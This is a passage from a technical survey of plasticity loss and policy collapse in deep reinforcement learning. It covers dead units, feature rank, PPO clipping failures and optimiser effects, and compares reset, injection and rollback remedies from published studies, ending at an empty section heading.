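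It is not known whether units die in practice because their inputs share an offset from zero. Earlier researchers found that dormant units, those with little or no activity, are most common in the layer with the most inputs. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) notes that this work did not settle the cause, and that no known experiment has varied the offset in a reinforcement learning agent. The offset cannot be the whole explanation, because a high learning rate can also kill units whose inputs are centred on zero.

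As units die, the last hidden layer has fewer ways to distinguish between states. States that once produced distinct patterns of activity start to produce similar ones, and their gradients point in the same few directions. An update meant for one state then changes the agent's behaviour in many others.

### Feature rank and capacity loss

Feature rank measures how many independent patterns the last hidden layer still produces. To calculate it, Moalla and colleagues pass a batch of states through the network and record the activity of all *D* units in that layer, with one row for each state. The singular values of this table, *s*₁ to *s*_D in decreasing order, measure how strongly the activity extends in each independent direction. The approximate feature rank is the smallest *k* for which

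(*s*₁² + … + *s*_k²) ÷ (*s*₁² + … + *s*_D²) > 0.99

The rank here is the smallest number of directions that together hold 99% of the variance. If the squared singular values are 90, 8, 1.5 and 0.5, two directions hold 98% and three hold 99.5%, so the rank is 3.

A low rank does not always indicate damage, because a network that ignores irrelevant detail also has one. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that useful compression is hard to distinguish from harmful merging of states. In the Atari games they tested, merging seemed to become harmful when the rank fell to single digits.

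Capacity loss is a more direct measure of a network's ability to learn. The experimenter takes a checkpoint, trains it on a fixed new target with a fixed budget, and records the remaining error. Moalla and colleagues used the outputs of a randomly initialised network as the target and tested 41 checkpoints from each run. For Atari, the budget was one pass over at least 36,000 steps of experience, or about 140 updates. A high capacity loss therefore means that the network learns slowly, but it might still fit the target with more training.

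### Collapse in PPO agents

Moalla and colleagues trained PPO agents on six Atari games for 100 million frames and on four simulated robot tasks for 5 million, with five random seeds per setting. They used separate networks for the policy and the critic and kept the learning rate constant. They varied the number of passes over each batch of experience, using 4, 6 or 8 for Atari and 10, 15 or 20 for the robot tasks. With more passes, the network trains more on old data before the next batch arrives.

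The policy network's pre-activations grew in every game and task. Its feature rank fell in five of the six Atari games and in seven of the eight robot experiments (four tasks, each run with tanh and with ReLU). Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks. More passes over the data made these collapses happen sooner, but they also happened with fewer passes if training went on long enough. Feature rank fell in more games than performance did, so a declining rank alone does not show that a collapse is imminent.

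The collapsed policies gave every action nearly the same probability, so their entropy was high. A high-entropy policy can still favour different actions in different states, but these policies could not. Nearly all the units in the last hidden layer were dead, so the output depended only on the bias, a constant that the network adds regardless of the input.

In most cases, the critic did not seem to cause the policy's collapse. In the game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the policy collapsed, and in most environments it dropped only after the policy had started to fail and rewards had become rarer. But in Gravitar, a game where rewards are rare from the start, the critic's rank collapsed first.

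### Why clipping fails when features align

PPO's clipping is meant to prevent large policy changes over a few updates, but it works on each sample separately. Suppose the optimiser raises an action's score in state *x*. If only the last layer changes, the same action's score in state *y* changes in proportion to the dot product of the two states' features. Clipping relies on these side effects being small on average. If the features are collinear (all along one line), the side effects can match or exceed the intended change.

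Moalla and colleagues illustrate this with two states, two actions and a single live unit. Suppose the unit's output is 1 in state *x* and 3 in state *y*, and the same action is good in both. The probability of the good action is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*d* × feature))

where *d* is the difference between the two actions' weights. At *d* = 0, the probability is 0.5 in both states. With ε = 0.1, clipping removes the incentive to raise it above 0.55.

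Training on either state raises *d*. The probability in state *y* reaches its limit of 0.55 at *d* = 0.067, when the probability in state *x* is still 0.517. Samples from *y* then stop contributing, but samples from *x* continue to raise *d* until the probability in *x* also reaches 0.55, at *d* = 0.201. By then the probability in *y* has risen by 29%, to 0.646, although clipping was supposed to stop the rise at 10%. Large steps can overshoot the limit further.

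If the unit's output is 1 in *x* and −1 in *y*, updates from the two states oppose each other. Raising the action's probability to 0.55 in *x* lowers it to 0.45 in *y*, even though the action is good in both states. Updates from one state can outweigh those from the other, leaving the good action less likely in the other state than before.

Measurements from training agree with the two-state example. As the features collapsed, the average probability ratio among actions below the clipping limit fell far below that limit. While the features were still varied, their quality had no significant relation to the size of these violations. Moalla and colleagues suspect a vicious circle in which poor features weaken clipping and the resulting policy changes damage the features further. The two-state example keeps its features fixed, so it supports only the claim that poor features weaken clipping.

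### Whether the damage is permanent

Moalla and colleagues call the collapse unrecoverable because of both capacity loss and PPO's lack of progress within each batch. In healthy training, PPO raises its objective on each new batch. Around the collapse, this gain shrank towards zero while capacity loss rose sharply. The policy's entropy was high, so a lack of varied actions could not explain this. After the collapse, the networks typically stopped changing.

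Each capacity test started with a fresh optimiser, so the poor results must come from the network's weights, not from anything the old optimiser had stored.

A completely dead ReLU layer could not learn even from perfect demonstrations if they came from states where all its units output zero. The last layer's weights receive no gradient because their inputs are all zero, and the earlier layers receive none because the dead units block it. Only the output biases can change, so the agent can learn which action is best on average but not how to adapt its actions to the state. However, Moalla and colleagues counted a ReLU unit as dead if it output zero throughout one batch of the agent's own experience. Demonstrations from states that a failing agent no longer reaches might activate some of these units again, but they did not test this.

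### What reduced the collapse

Moalla and colleagues tested several safeguards in the environments where collapse was worst. One was the penalty on changes in internal activity, which they call Proximal Feature Optimization:

penalty = average of (current pre-activations − pre-activations under the policy that collected the batch)²

where the square is the sum over all the units it covers. With this penalty, performance no longer collapsed in Phoenix or NameThisGame, across 15 runs in each game. The pre-activations were smaller, fewer units died, the feature rank was higher and the capacity loss was lower. Because all of these improved together, the experiment cannot identify which of them had been causing the collapse.

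Another safeguard was to let the policy and the critic share all their layers except the last. This improved performance in Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent, but worsened it in Gravitar. To test whether reward frequency mattered, Moalla and colleagues hid each reward in Phoenix with 90% probability. Sharing layers then harmed performance there too. This fits their explanation that a critic with few rewards to predict develops poor features, which the policy then shares.

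Both safeguards were preventive. The penalty would probably do little to restore a collapsed agent, because it pulls the pre-activations towards their values under the previous policy, and the units are already dead at those values.

### Stale averages in the optimiser

Damage can also come from the way Adam chooses the size of its steps. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average *m* of recent gradients and a running average *v* of their squares, and changes the weight by

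learning rate × *m* ÷ √*v*

By default, Adam's average *m* loses 10% of its old content at each update and *v* loses only 0.1%, so *m* reflects roughly the last 10 updates and *v* the last 1,000. Optimizers like Adam come from supervised learning, where the objective stays the same, as *Adam on Local Time* points out. In Moalla's Atari runs with four passes over each batch, each batch produced 16 updates, so *v* covered about 60 batches, each collected by a different version of the policy.

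This long memory causes problems when gradients stay small for a while and then grow. Suppose the gradient for one weight has been close to zero for thousands of updates and then jumps to a constant value. The table shows the size of the resulting steps as a multiple of the learning rate.

| Updates since the jump | Default memory | *v* forgets as fast as *m* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 0.6 |
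| 12 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

With Adam's default settings, the steps are more than three times their normal size for about 100 updates. The new gradient doesn't need to be large in absolute terms, because its size cancels out when *m* is divided by √*v*. If the averages *m* and *v* use the same decay rate, no step can exceed the learning rate.

*Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dohare et al., 2023) showed that PPO can collapse in long training runs. It recommended that Adam's running average of squared gradients (*v*) decay as fast as its running average of gradients (*m*). An oversized step can also move the policy to a region where it collects few informative samples, a risk Kumar and colleagues describe for their bidding agents.

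Later tests suggest this is only part of the problem. Moalla and colleagues tried matching the two rates, and also erasing both averages after every batch. On Atari, both changes slowed the growth of the pre-activations, raised the feature rank, and sometimes improved performance. Neither was enough to prevent collapse, and both gave poor results in Gravitar.

*Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024) describes a PPO agent that reached an average score of 800 on a driving task and became unstable after 600,000 steps. When both of Adam's running averages were set to lose 1% per update, the agent reached 700 in under 100,000 steps but then collapsed quickly. This is weak evidence against equal decay rates as a remedy, because the change also lengthened the memory of *m*, the running average of gradients, from 10 updates to 100.

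*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* reports that the KL divergence between successive policies grew during training without bounds on the weights and stayed small with them. Adam was the optimiser in both cases, so Adam's moving averages of the gradients cannot alone explain the difference. Large weights may make a network more sensitive to each step, in which case the optimiser and the growing weights may cause the damage together.

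### Gradual plasticity loss and sudden value instability

An agent that learns from a replay buffer can also fail because its critic's estimates diverge. Divergence can be hard to distinguish from plasticity loss, since both can ruin performance and damage the network. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) tracked the two separately. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a policy and critics from a buffer, on three simulated tasks with a walker, a quadruped and a humanoid, and added random noise to the observations or the actions.

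They measured plasticity by asking the critic to fit its own current predictions plus random offsets:

plasticity = (error before training − error after training) ÷ error before training

A value of 0.8 means that a fixed number of updates removed 80% of the error. Building the target around the current predictions keeps the initial error about the same throughout training, so measurements from different points in training are comparable. Bordne and Biedenkapp also recorded the highest value the critic predicted in its training batches to detect diverging estimates.

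On the quadruped task, most runs that did no better than random actions had lost nearly all their plasticity, and more runs ended up in this state as the noise increased. In ordinary SAC with the strongest observation noise, the value estimates also exploded, and training did not recover. On the humanoid task, the estimates did not explode, and many agents failed under strong noise with only mild plasticity loss. On the easier walker task, noise left the networks more plastic on average, and agents with higher plasticity scored slightly worse.

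Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that value instability is more dangerous than plasticity loss for SAC in noisy environments. They describe value instability as sudden and catastrophic, whereas plasticity loss alone tends to cause a gradual decline. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, mostly prevented the value estimates from diverging but still allowed some plasticity loss, which gives some support to this distinction.

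Bordne and Biedenkapp treat diverging estimates as one possible cause of severe plasticity loss, because earlier work found that fitting targets far from zero is particularly damaging. A critic whose estimates diverge on the quadruped task would therefore be expected to lose plasticity as well. The study covers three tasks with five seeds per setting, and it relates plasticity to final scores only by correlation. Many of the failed agents had never learned the task, so their failures are not collapses in the sense used here.

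*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) similarly distinguishes a collapsed representation from divergence in the size of the critic's value estimates (|Q|), in SAC agents that make many updates per step of experience. Either problem can occur without the other. On the HalfCheetah task, the critics met the paper's criteria for a collapsed representation, but their estimates did not diverge. In one setting on the Hopper task, a warning rule for divergence flagged a run whose representation had not collapsed.

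The SAC paper and Moalla and colleagues use "collapse" for different things, which is why the claim in the SAC paper's title seems to contradict Moalla's findings. The SAC paper uses the word to describe the critic's internal activity, not a fall in return. In 204 of its 234 runs, the critic's rank was highest before any training, so much of the measured decline in rank may reflect ordinary learning. In HalfCheetah, about three quarters of the units were dormant, so a quarter could still carry a training signal, while almost none could in Moalla's collapsed policies.

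### Disagreement over the cause

Researchers agree that these symptoms often appear together but disagree about which one causes the others. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to collect jewels in small mazes over ten rounds, with the environment changing after each round. In one version, the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones. Agents that continued from their old weights still got worse from round to round compared with agents that started each round with fresh weights. Since the task had not become harder, this is good evidence that the earlier training had harmed the network.

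They then compared nine training methods under three kinds of change to see which measurements correlated with a loss of performance. The size of the weights accounted for 25% of the variation in training reward and the number of dead units for 21%. Policy entropy, the size of the gradients and the size of the weight changes accounted for almost none. When they put all five measurements into one statistical model, dead units no longer helped predict training reward, which suggests that units die because weights grow. In mazes the agents had not trained on, however, dead units were the only useful predictor.

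Juliani and Ash caution that these correlations do not establish a cause. Several of the nine methods shrink the weights or pull them back towards their starting values, so smaller weights could partly reflect the use of those methods. Earlier studies of agents with replay buffers also pointed to different predictors, the size of the gradients in one and the size of the weight changes in another.

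*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of how training weakens learning in agents with replay buffers. Suppose a network perfectly fits the first *k* − 1 episodes and the agent then adds another. The old episodes produce no gradient, because the network is already at the minimum of their error. The new one makes up 1/*k* of the buffer, so the gradient at the start of the next round shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*. The 100th episode has 1% of the influence it would have alone, and the 10,000th has 0.01%. To compensate, Wu and colleagues sampled recent experience more often during training, which improved the performance of several algorithms.

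The derivation considers only the last step of an episode, where the target includes no estimate of future reward, so it leaves out the effect of changing targets. In practice, buffers also have a maximum size, so the new data's share stops shrinking once the buffer is full. The explanation can't account for Moalla's results, because they come from PPO, which discards each batch after using it.

The other cause that Wu and colleagues propose, a drop in the rank of the neural tangent kernel, is closer to the two-state example. The kernel is a table of dot products between the gradients of a network's output in different states. If its rank is low, the network cannot adjust its outputs in those states independently. A large, randomly initialised network almost certainly has a full-rank kernel. That guarantee no longer applies once each round of training starts from the weights of the last,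 so the rank could drop, though this does not prove that it does.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied PPO policies that draw each continuous action from a normal distribution. They found that the distribution's standard deviation σ, which sets how random the actions are, had a significant effect on plasticity loss. One possible reason is that the gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the mean is (action − mean) ÷ σ², which is typically about 1/σ in size. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 therefore typically makes this gradient about ten times larger. Grieco and colleagues write that the causes of plasticity loss have not been clearly identified.

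Researchers also disagree about which units have lost the ability to learn. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) found that low activity is a poor sign of this loss in newer networks with layer normalisation and shortcut connections, and proposed measuring each unit's gradient instead. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) tested a separate category of "stagnant" units in teams of agents playing a combat game. Resetting these units during training gave a win rate of 55%, compared with 50% for resetting inactive ones. The paper concludes that stagnant units are the main cause of plasticity loss, but the result shows only that they are better units to reset.

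*AltNet* (2025) uses an agent's performance as a proxy for its plasticity because the cause of plasticity loss is unknown. That is reasonable for comparing remedies but risky for diagnosis, because agents can stall for other reasons. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues traced some plateaus in PPO to sampled data that had become a poor guide to the true objective, rather than to a lack of capacity (*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, 2026). Such an agent should still do well on a capacity test, and a new network would not make its samples more informative.

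## Resetting part or all of the network

One way to deal with a damaged network is to replace some or all of its weights with new random ones. This restores the network's ability to learn but erases whatever skill the old weights held. The loss is less serious for agents such as deep Q-networks and SAC than for most others, because they keep their replay buffer after the reset and can immediately train the new network on the experience already collected.

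### A fresh network with a failed agent's data

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested whether a failing agent lacks good data or cannot learn from the data it has. They trained SAC to make a simulated four-legged robot run, updating the networks nine times per step of experience instead of the usual once, and the agent performed poorly. They then gave the failed agent's replay buffer to a new agent with random weights and trained the new agent in the same way. Across ten runs, its return rose quickly and approached the maximum for the task.

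The failed agent had therefore collected good enough data, but its network could not use it. Fresh weights alone were not enough, because the failed agent had also started with fresh weights, but with an empty buffer. Fresh weights worked when combined with a full buffer. This experiment comes closer to testing a cure than most reset experiments do, because the intervention came after the failure. However, the failed agent had never learned to run, so it had no lost skill to regain.

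In a separate experiment, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues caused the damage on purpose. A SAC agent collected 100 steps of experience, made 100,000 updates on them (1,000 per step), and then trained normally at one update per step. After almost a million more steps, the agent had not recovered. Penalising large weights did not help at any of the eleven strengths they tried.

They named the effect primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience that harms later learning. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes how researchers have since shifted towards causes that are easier to measure, such as dead units, growing weights and falling feature rank. Bordne and Biedenkapp mention another explanation, by Hussing and colleagues, in which the critic's estimates diverge early because the first samples cover too few actions. A reset could help under any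 of these explanations, so its success does not show which one is right.

A fresh network can also learn better than a damaged one when the training targets are good from the outset. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a deep Q-network with many dormant units to copy the outputs of an agent that played well. The network got worse as training went on, while a randomly initialised one kept improving. Repairing a collapsed agent by imitation may therefore require resetting it first.

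### Resetting on a schedule

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues reset the last few layers or the whole network at fixed intervals during training. Each reset draws new random weights and clears the optimiser's averages for them, but leaves the replay buffer unchanged. Training then continues as before.

"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" tests periodic resets on three agents and reports average scores that leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs. With every layer reset every 200,000 steps, SAC's average score on ten control tasks rose from 501 to 656. DrQ, which learns from images, had the last three of its seven layers reset at the same interval, and its score rose from 569 to 762. SPR, an agent for Atari games, had only the last of its five layers reset, every 20,000 steps. Its score rose from 0.380 to 0.478, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player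 scores 1.

The benefit depended heavily on how many updates the agent made per step of experience. The table gives SAC's average score on the ten control tasks.

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, resets lowered the average, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. One reason may be that a new network needs time to catch up. If it needs 100,000 updates to relearn the task, that takes 100,000 steps at one update per step, which is half the interval between resets, but only about 3,000 steps at 32 updates per step. In the experiments with 32 updates per step, agents returned to their earlier level within a few thousand steps. More updates also do more damage to a network without resets, so there is more for a reset to repair.

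Some of the clearest gains came in runs where the critic had failed. In a pole-balancing task with rare rewards, DrQ without resets made no progress, although it reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts. In a robot walking task, the critic's value estimates diverged and were still far too high after hundreds of thousands of steps. DrQ with scheduled resets learned a nearly optimal policy in both cases. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues explain that a reset gives the critic a second chance to find a stable solution. They show only one run of each kind but write that such failures were frequent.

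In further tests on DrQ, agents whose replay buffer was emptied at each reset had to learn almost from scratch. Clearing the optimiser's averages without changing the weights had no effect. Restoring the network's original starting weights worked as well as drawing new ones, so an unlucky start was not the problem. The first reset brought the largest gain and was enough on some tasks, but others needed continued resets. In the *AltNet* experiments, performance similarly declined when resets stopped after 400,000 steps. A single reset may therefore help only temporarily, since the training that damaged the first network can also damage its replacement.

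How many layers to reset also depends on the agent. Resetting all of SPR's layers noticeably harmed its performance, probably because features for recognising game images take a long time to relearn. SAC, which reads joint positions and speeds directly, tolerated a full reset. Resetting only the output layer is not enough if the layer before it is dead, as the last hidden layer was in Moalla's collapsed PPO policies. The new output weights cannot learn from a dead layer, so that layer has to be reset as well.

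Bordne and Biedenkapp tested full resets of SAC every 200,000 steps while adding noise to its observations. Resets improved final performance on the quadruped and humanoid tasks but not on the easier walker task. Averaged over the tasks, their advantage over ordinary SAC grew with the noise. On the humanoid task, though, every method did equally badly at one of the stronger noise levels. Resets with layer normalisation did worse than resets alone at every noise level. These resets also followed a schedule, so the results do not show what a reset would do for an agent that had learned the task and then collapsed.

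### Shrinking weights and replacing selected units

A gentler option is to move each weight only part of the way towards a fresh random value:

new weight = (1 − *r*) × old weight + *r* × random weight

A full reset has *r* = 1. Shrink-and-perturb, which Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams proposed in 2020, uses separate strengths for the two parts:

new weight = (1 − *s*) × old weight + *p* × noise

The rule treats every weight in the network the same way. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) applied it once every 1,000 updates in a long test on a simulated ant, with *s* = 0.001 and *p* = 0.005. At that value of *s*, halving a weight would take about 700 applications with no training in between.

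In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking every weight by the same factor scales all the outputs equally, so an agent that picks the action with the highest value still picks the same one. Only the added noise can revive a dead unit, because shrinking brings a negative pre-activation closer to zero without making it positive.

ReDo, short for "recycling dormant neurons", resets only the units that seem to do nothing. Sokar and colleagues give each unit a score:

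score = unit's average absolute output ÷ mean of these averages over its layer

Suppose four units in a layer have average outputs of 4, 3, 0.92 and 0.08. Dividing each output by the layer's mean of 2 gives scores of 2, 1.5, 0.46 and 0.04. At the usual threshold of 0.1, only the last unit counts as dormant. At regular intervals, the program gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

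Resetting a completely silent unit does not change the network's outputs. The unit is now active, so its outgoing weights receive a gradient and soon move away from zero, and then its incoming weights can learn too. But the score only compares units within the same layer. If every unit in the layer is silent, the score is zero divided by zero, so a fully collapsed layer needs a separate rule.

Sokar and colleagues found that dormant units rarely became active again on their own, and that removing them did not affect performance. They compared ReDo with plain resets and a penalty on large weights, using deep Q-networks on 17 Atari games with five runs per game. At one update per step, four times the default for this agent, ReDo scored best. It also prevented the drop in performance that occurred in ordinary deep Q-networks as updates became more frequent. ReDo recycled units throughout training,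 so this too is evidence of prevention rather than recovery.

Continual backpropagation replaces units a few at a time instead of in periodic sweeps. It keeps a running average of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

utility ← β × utility + (1 − β) × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

After each update, the program replaces a small fraction of the units, choosing those with the lowest utility. As in ReDo, a new unit gets random incoming weights and zero outgoing ones. The zero outgoing weights would give it the lowest utility, so the program protects it from replacement until it reaches a minimum age.

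McCutcheon and colleagues selected a replacement rate of 0.003 for the ant, with a minimum age of 100 updates. At that rate, a layer of 32 units replaces one about every 13 updates, so roughly seven units are always under the minimum age. The network keeps its ability to learn, but part of it is always untrained.

### Adding a new network without changing the outputs

A reset changes the agent's behaviour abruptly, which can affect learning by making the agent explore. This makes it hard to tell how much of any later improvement comes from restored plasticity. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* by adding new weights to the network without changing its outputs at first.

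They divide the network into an encoder, which turns the input into features, and a head, which turns the features into predictions. They then freeze the old head and create two identical new heads with random weights, of which only one is trainable. The output becomes

output = old head + trainable new head − frozen copy of the new head

Suppose the old head predicts a value of 5 for some action and both new heads give 0.3. The total is still 5, because the trainable head's output is added and the other new head's is subtracted. If training raises the trainable head's output to 1.3, the total rises to 6. The number of trainable weights stays the same, so any improvement cannot come from training more weights.

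Experimenters can use the method to test why an agent has stopped improving. They take a saved copy of the agent, inject new heads, continue training, and compare the result with the same agent trained without the injection. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues did this with Double DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network, on Atari games with three random seeds. In Phoenix, the ordinary agent had stopped improving, and the injected one finished with twice its score. In Space Invaders, the ordinary agent was still improving, but the injected one improved faster late in training.

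In Assault, plasticity injection did not help an agent that had stopped improving, because the agent was failing to explore rather than failing to learn. At a score of about 2,800, the game enters a phase that requires an action the agent had not needed before.

These are among the best-controlled tests of treating an agent mid-training, because both copies start from the same weights. But the agents had plateaued rather than collapsed. Across 57 games, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues report an overall score 20% higher than that of other methods for restoring plasticity during training. They also note that injection, unlike a plain reset, does not need a replay buffer.

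Injection is less useful for a collapsed agent because keeping the outputs the same preserves the bad behaviour. If the critic's estimates have grown to thousands of times their true size, the frozen old head keeps producing them and the new head has to learn an equally large correction, whereas a reset removes them. Injection might still help if the dead units are in the agent's head and the encoder can still distinguish states, because the new head would have live units.

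*Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used injection to compare the policy network with the critic in agents that learn from images. Results on two simulated running tasks suggested that learning was slow mainly because the critic lost plasticity. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues had also found that resetting DrQ's critic helped most, although resetting all the networks was the most reliable choice. The critic may matter so much because DrQ's image-processing layers learn only from the critic's errors.

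### Avoiding the drop after a reset

A robot whose policy has just been fully reset moves at random until it relearns the task. This only wastes time in a simulator, but a real robot could damage itself or hurt someone. In *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) therefore train several agents on one shared buffer and reset them in turn, so that at least one is always trained.

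At each step, every agent proposes an action. The critic that has gone longest without a reset estimates the value of each proposal, and the program picks one at random with probabilities

probability of proposal *k* ∝ exp( β × value of *k* ÷ highest value )

(Kim and colleagues print the formula with β in the opposite place, but in their experiments a larger β makes a newly reset agent act less often, which fits this version.) Suppose there are two agents, one trained and one newly reset, and β is 50. If the critic values the trained agent's action at 100 and the reset agent's at 90, the reset agent acts 0.7% of the time. If the values are 100 and 99, the reset agent acts 38% of the time.

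The second case may be common. A value estimate assumes that the agent will act well afterwards, so a single bad movement can look almost harmless even if a long series of them would make the robot fall. This would explain why performance can still drop somewhat. In a humanoid running task with two agents, Kim and colleagues nearly eliminated the drops by raising β to 300.

In experiments on simulated robots, Atari games and small grid mazes, the ensemble did better overall than plain resets, including at low numbers of updates per step. On the humanoid task, performance fell to its starting level after each plain reset, while the ensemble's performance hardly changed. In a four-room maze, only the ensemble learned to reach the goal, and it did much worse without its resets.

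Kim and colleagues also tested the method on safety tasks, counting unsafe events during training. Plain resets slightly improved the return but made unsafe events much more frequent, because resetting erased what the network had learned about avoiding them. The ensemble achieved a higher return with far fewer unsafe events. In this test, it also used a critic's estimate of the danger to choose actions.

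AltNet keeps newly reset networks from acting at all. It uses two networks, one that acts and one that only learns from the shared buffer. At each switch, the learner takes over and the network that had been acting is wiped and becomes the new learner. The interval between switches is

200,000 ÷ (updates per step × number of networks)

With two networks, a switch comes every 100,000 steps at one update per step and every 25,000 steps at four. In both cases, a network has received 100,000 updates before it acts.

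On four simulated robot tasks, at one and four updates per step, AltNet's average return over training was 12% higher than with plain resets and 6% higher than with a reset ensemble. The size of the lead over the ensemble is uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives different figures for some of the same conditions, which imply a lead of about 11%. The ensemble also had sharp drops in performance in these tests, but they may partly reflect its β setting of 50, rather than the 300 at which Kim and colleagues nearly eliminated the drops.

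Shrinking AltNet's two networks so that together they had as many weights as the single SAC agent hardly changed the results, but cutting the buffer from a million steps to 400,000 made them worse. The alternation, like the ensemble, was in place from the start of training. An agent that has already collapsed has little performance left to protect, so a plain reset would lose less.

### Agents without a replay buffer

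PPO keeps no replay buffer, so a full reset leaves the agent with neither its skill nor its data. It cannot be expected to do better than a new agent trained with the remaining budget.

AltNet tested resets with PPO on a simulated four-legged ant over 10 million steps. Ordinary PPO reached a moderate return and then declined. With plain resets, the return collapsed after each reset. When two networks alternated, the return reached nearly twice that of ordinary PPO and stayed there until training ended. The second network had learned from the acting network's experience before taking over, which partly makes up for PPO's lack of a replay buffer.

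The test put plain resets at a disadvantage. AltNet lists a reset interval of 200,000 steps, or about 98 batches. If the plain resets used the same interval, the agent never had more than about 98 batches to learn to walk. Longer intervals would have given it more time, but each reset would still have erased everything it had learned.

Juliani and Ash compared remedies in their study of PPO and found that methods that preserve plasticity in agents with replay buffers often don't help in on-policy training, according to the summary in *AltNet*. An agent without a replay buffer can instead train the fresh network to imitate the old policy, an approach that Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues credit to Igl and colleagues. This works only while the old policy is still good, since a copy of a collapsed policy would also fail. Resetting a language model to random weights would erase its knowledge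 of language, so engineers restart it from the base model instead.

Partial resets are better suited to PPO because they leave most of the network intact. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Dohare and colleagues studied continual learning with a simulated ant on ground whose friction kept changing. McCutcheon and colleagues built a similar test in a different simulator, with different rewards and dynamics, so their scores can't be compared with the original ones. They trained PPO for 400 million steps and changed the friction every 20 million.

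Their own method, calibrated partial resets, judges a unit's usefulness by the size of the gradients of its incoming weights, averaged over time and divided by the layer's mean. Every 1,000 updates, it moves the incoming weights a fraction *r* of the way towards fresh random values and shrinks the outgoing weights by the same fraction:

*r* = ρ × min( 2 ÷ (1 + exp(16 × (usefulness − 1))), 1 )

With ρ = 0.015, the setting for the ant, a unit of average or lower usefulness moves by 1.5%. A unit 10% above average moves by 0.5%, and one 50% above average moves by 0.001%. In practice, the rule moves the less useful units slightly and leaves the others nearly unchanged.

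The table shows the typical returns over 15 runs. ReGraMa is the method from *Measure gradients, not activations!*, which resets units with small gradients.

| Method | Peak return | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 8,034 | −1,921 |
| Shrink-and-perturb | 7,812 | −341 |
| Continual backpropagation | 7,495 | 5,643 |
| ReGraMa | 6,804 | 4,635 |
| ReDo | 6,459 | 3,883 |
| Calibrated partial resets | 8,380 | 7,494 |

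McCutcheon and colleagues counted a collapse when the return fell at least 8,000 below an earlier peak for at least 4 million steps. By this measure, their method was the only one without a collapse. When they halved the required drop to 4,000, it still had none, while agents without resets and those that fully replaced selected units collapsed in more than 40% of runs. Results varied widely between runs. At least a quarter of the shrink-and-perturb runs finished at around 7,500 or higher, about as well as the typical run with calibrated partial resets, and at least a quarter of the ReDo runs ended near the bottom.

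Some of the gap may come from the settings. McCutcheon and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best final return. With these, ReDo reset every unit below 65% of its layer's average activity, every 100 updates, while Sokar and colleagues usually used a threshold of 10%. McCutcheon and colleagues also deliberately collected small batches, and larger ones delayed collapse in agents without resets. They did not include plain full resets in the comparison.

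Every method in the table was active from the first step, so the experiment tests prevention and does not show how well such small changes would restore a collapsed network. Moving a weight by 1.5% every 1,000 updates takes about 46,000 updates to remove half of its old value, if training does not change it in the meantime. An engineer might need a larger ρ or more frequent resets for a network that has already collapsed.

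### What a reset leaves unrepaired

If the reward was faulty, the replay buffer contains faulty rewards, and the new network can learn the same unwanted behaviour from them, perhaps faster than before because it learns better. The engineer has to correct the stored rewards as well as the source of new ones. Similarly, if an agent never tried the action it needs, as in Assault, the buffer contains no example of it.

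Resets can also lower an agent's performance. Kim and colleagues applied plain resets to deep Q-networks in the Atari game Demon Attack, and the score fell from 1,088 to 356 with four updates per step. It also fell with one and two. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues found that resets raised SPR's score in the same game from 1,292 to 2,778. Both groups reset only the last layer, so the depth of the reset cannot explain the difference. SPR also trains its network to predict its own future features, which may have given it better features to relearn from after each reset. But even SPR did worse with resets in Pong, going from winning by an average of 2 points to losing by 9.

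How long ago the agent collapsed also matters. DrQ's buffer holds only the most recent 100,000 steps, so if the agent trains for another 100,000 after collapsing, the buffer contains no experience from before the collapse. The failed SAC agent's data were good enough to train a new network, but a robot that has spent those 100,000 steps falling over may have little other data. Its old skill then remains only in a copy of the weights saved before the collapse.

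## Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Rollback replaces an agent's current weights with a copy saved before the collapse. It restores the agent's skill at once, whereas a reset requires the agent to relearn it. A walking robot that scored 3,000 when the engineer saved its weights should score about 3,000 again once the engineer reloads them, as long as the robot and its surroundings have not changed. Whether the robot then improves or collapses again depends on what else the engineer restores, which checkpoint they choose, and what they change before training resumes.

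### What a checkpoint has to contain

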